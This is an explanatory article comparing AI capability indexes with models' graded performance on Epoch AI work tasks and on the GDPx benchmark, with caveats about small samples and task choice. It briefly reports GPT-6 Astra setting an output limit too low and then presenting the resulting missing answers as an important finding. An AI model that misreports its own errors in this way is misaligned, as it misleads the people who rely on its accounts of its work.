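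Estimates can also change when new results arrive. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 23, GPT-6 Astra had risen from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166. Argon also had 166. Epoch AI's index therefore ranks GPT-6 Astra ahead of Argon, as Artificial Analysis does, but it can't show which model is better for an accountant. It also depends on which benchmarks are available.

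### Which index better predicts useful work?

Epoch AI has compared its Capabilities Index with models' results on its staff's real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch's November test of those two models and four others. The two roughly tied at the top of the index, where Fable 5.2 has a record 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). On the work tasks, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

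The November test probably closely followed the design of an earlier round in October, which Mantell and Stewart describe. In that round, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and experiment planning. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

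People then graded the results against rubrics based on what Epoch AI expects of its employees. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements, and 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The missing 35% may also contain the hardest parts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

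The 17-point gap is large, but it comes from a small test. If the November round also had 11 equally weighted tasks, Fable 5.2 could have gained that lead by succeeding fully on just two tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra failed completely. With one attempt per task, luck could have a considerable effect. All the work also comes from one research organization, which has its own ideas of good writing and design.

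The choice of tasks also lowers the scores. Before the October results came out, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that step. The averages are therefore a poor measure of how much of Epoch AI's total work models can do.

Vals looks slightly better than Artificial Analysis as a guide to this one result. Six models rank between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Vals index, and none do on Artificial Analysis. But Fable 5.2 ranks first on both, and one pair of models isn't enough to show which index is more useful.

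Like Artificial Analysis, the GDPx benchmark ranks GPT-6.2 Astra above Google's models, while Vals ranks four Gemini models above it. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon fifth with 10.9% and Gemini 4 Neon sixth with 10.1%.

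Kan and colleagues reject choosing tasks by GDP share, and instead select the fields where they expect the best models to have the greatest effect. They therefore include science and engineering, as Artificial Analysis does, so the agreement may again reflect the choice of subjects. In three fields, models sometimes refuse tasks for safety reasons, which also affects the scores. Kan and colleagues published a second ranking that excludes those fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, and OpenAI's model came first on that one as well. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 on the main ranking equals only about six tasks, so it is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better.

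The tasks in all these tests are also simpler than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid work and found that each gives the model one fixed request, with no chance to ask what the client wants or respond to feedback. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful assistants, but they do not expect the scores to show that a model can replace a worker. They also found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. Because one model's scores can differ this much between two benchmarks of economically valuable work, the level of a score is weak evidence of how much of the economy a model could take over.

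Comparing the two indexes properly would require independently graded work from many more than six models, and each index's ranking from before the grading began. With only six models, the rank correlation between an index and the work scores must reach about 0.89 to be convincing evidence of any relationship, and showing that one index predicts better than the other would take considerably more data.
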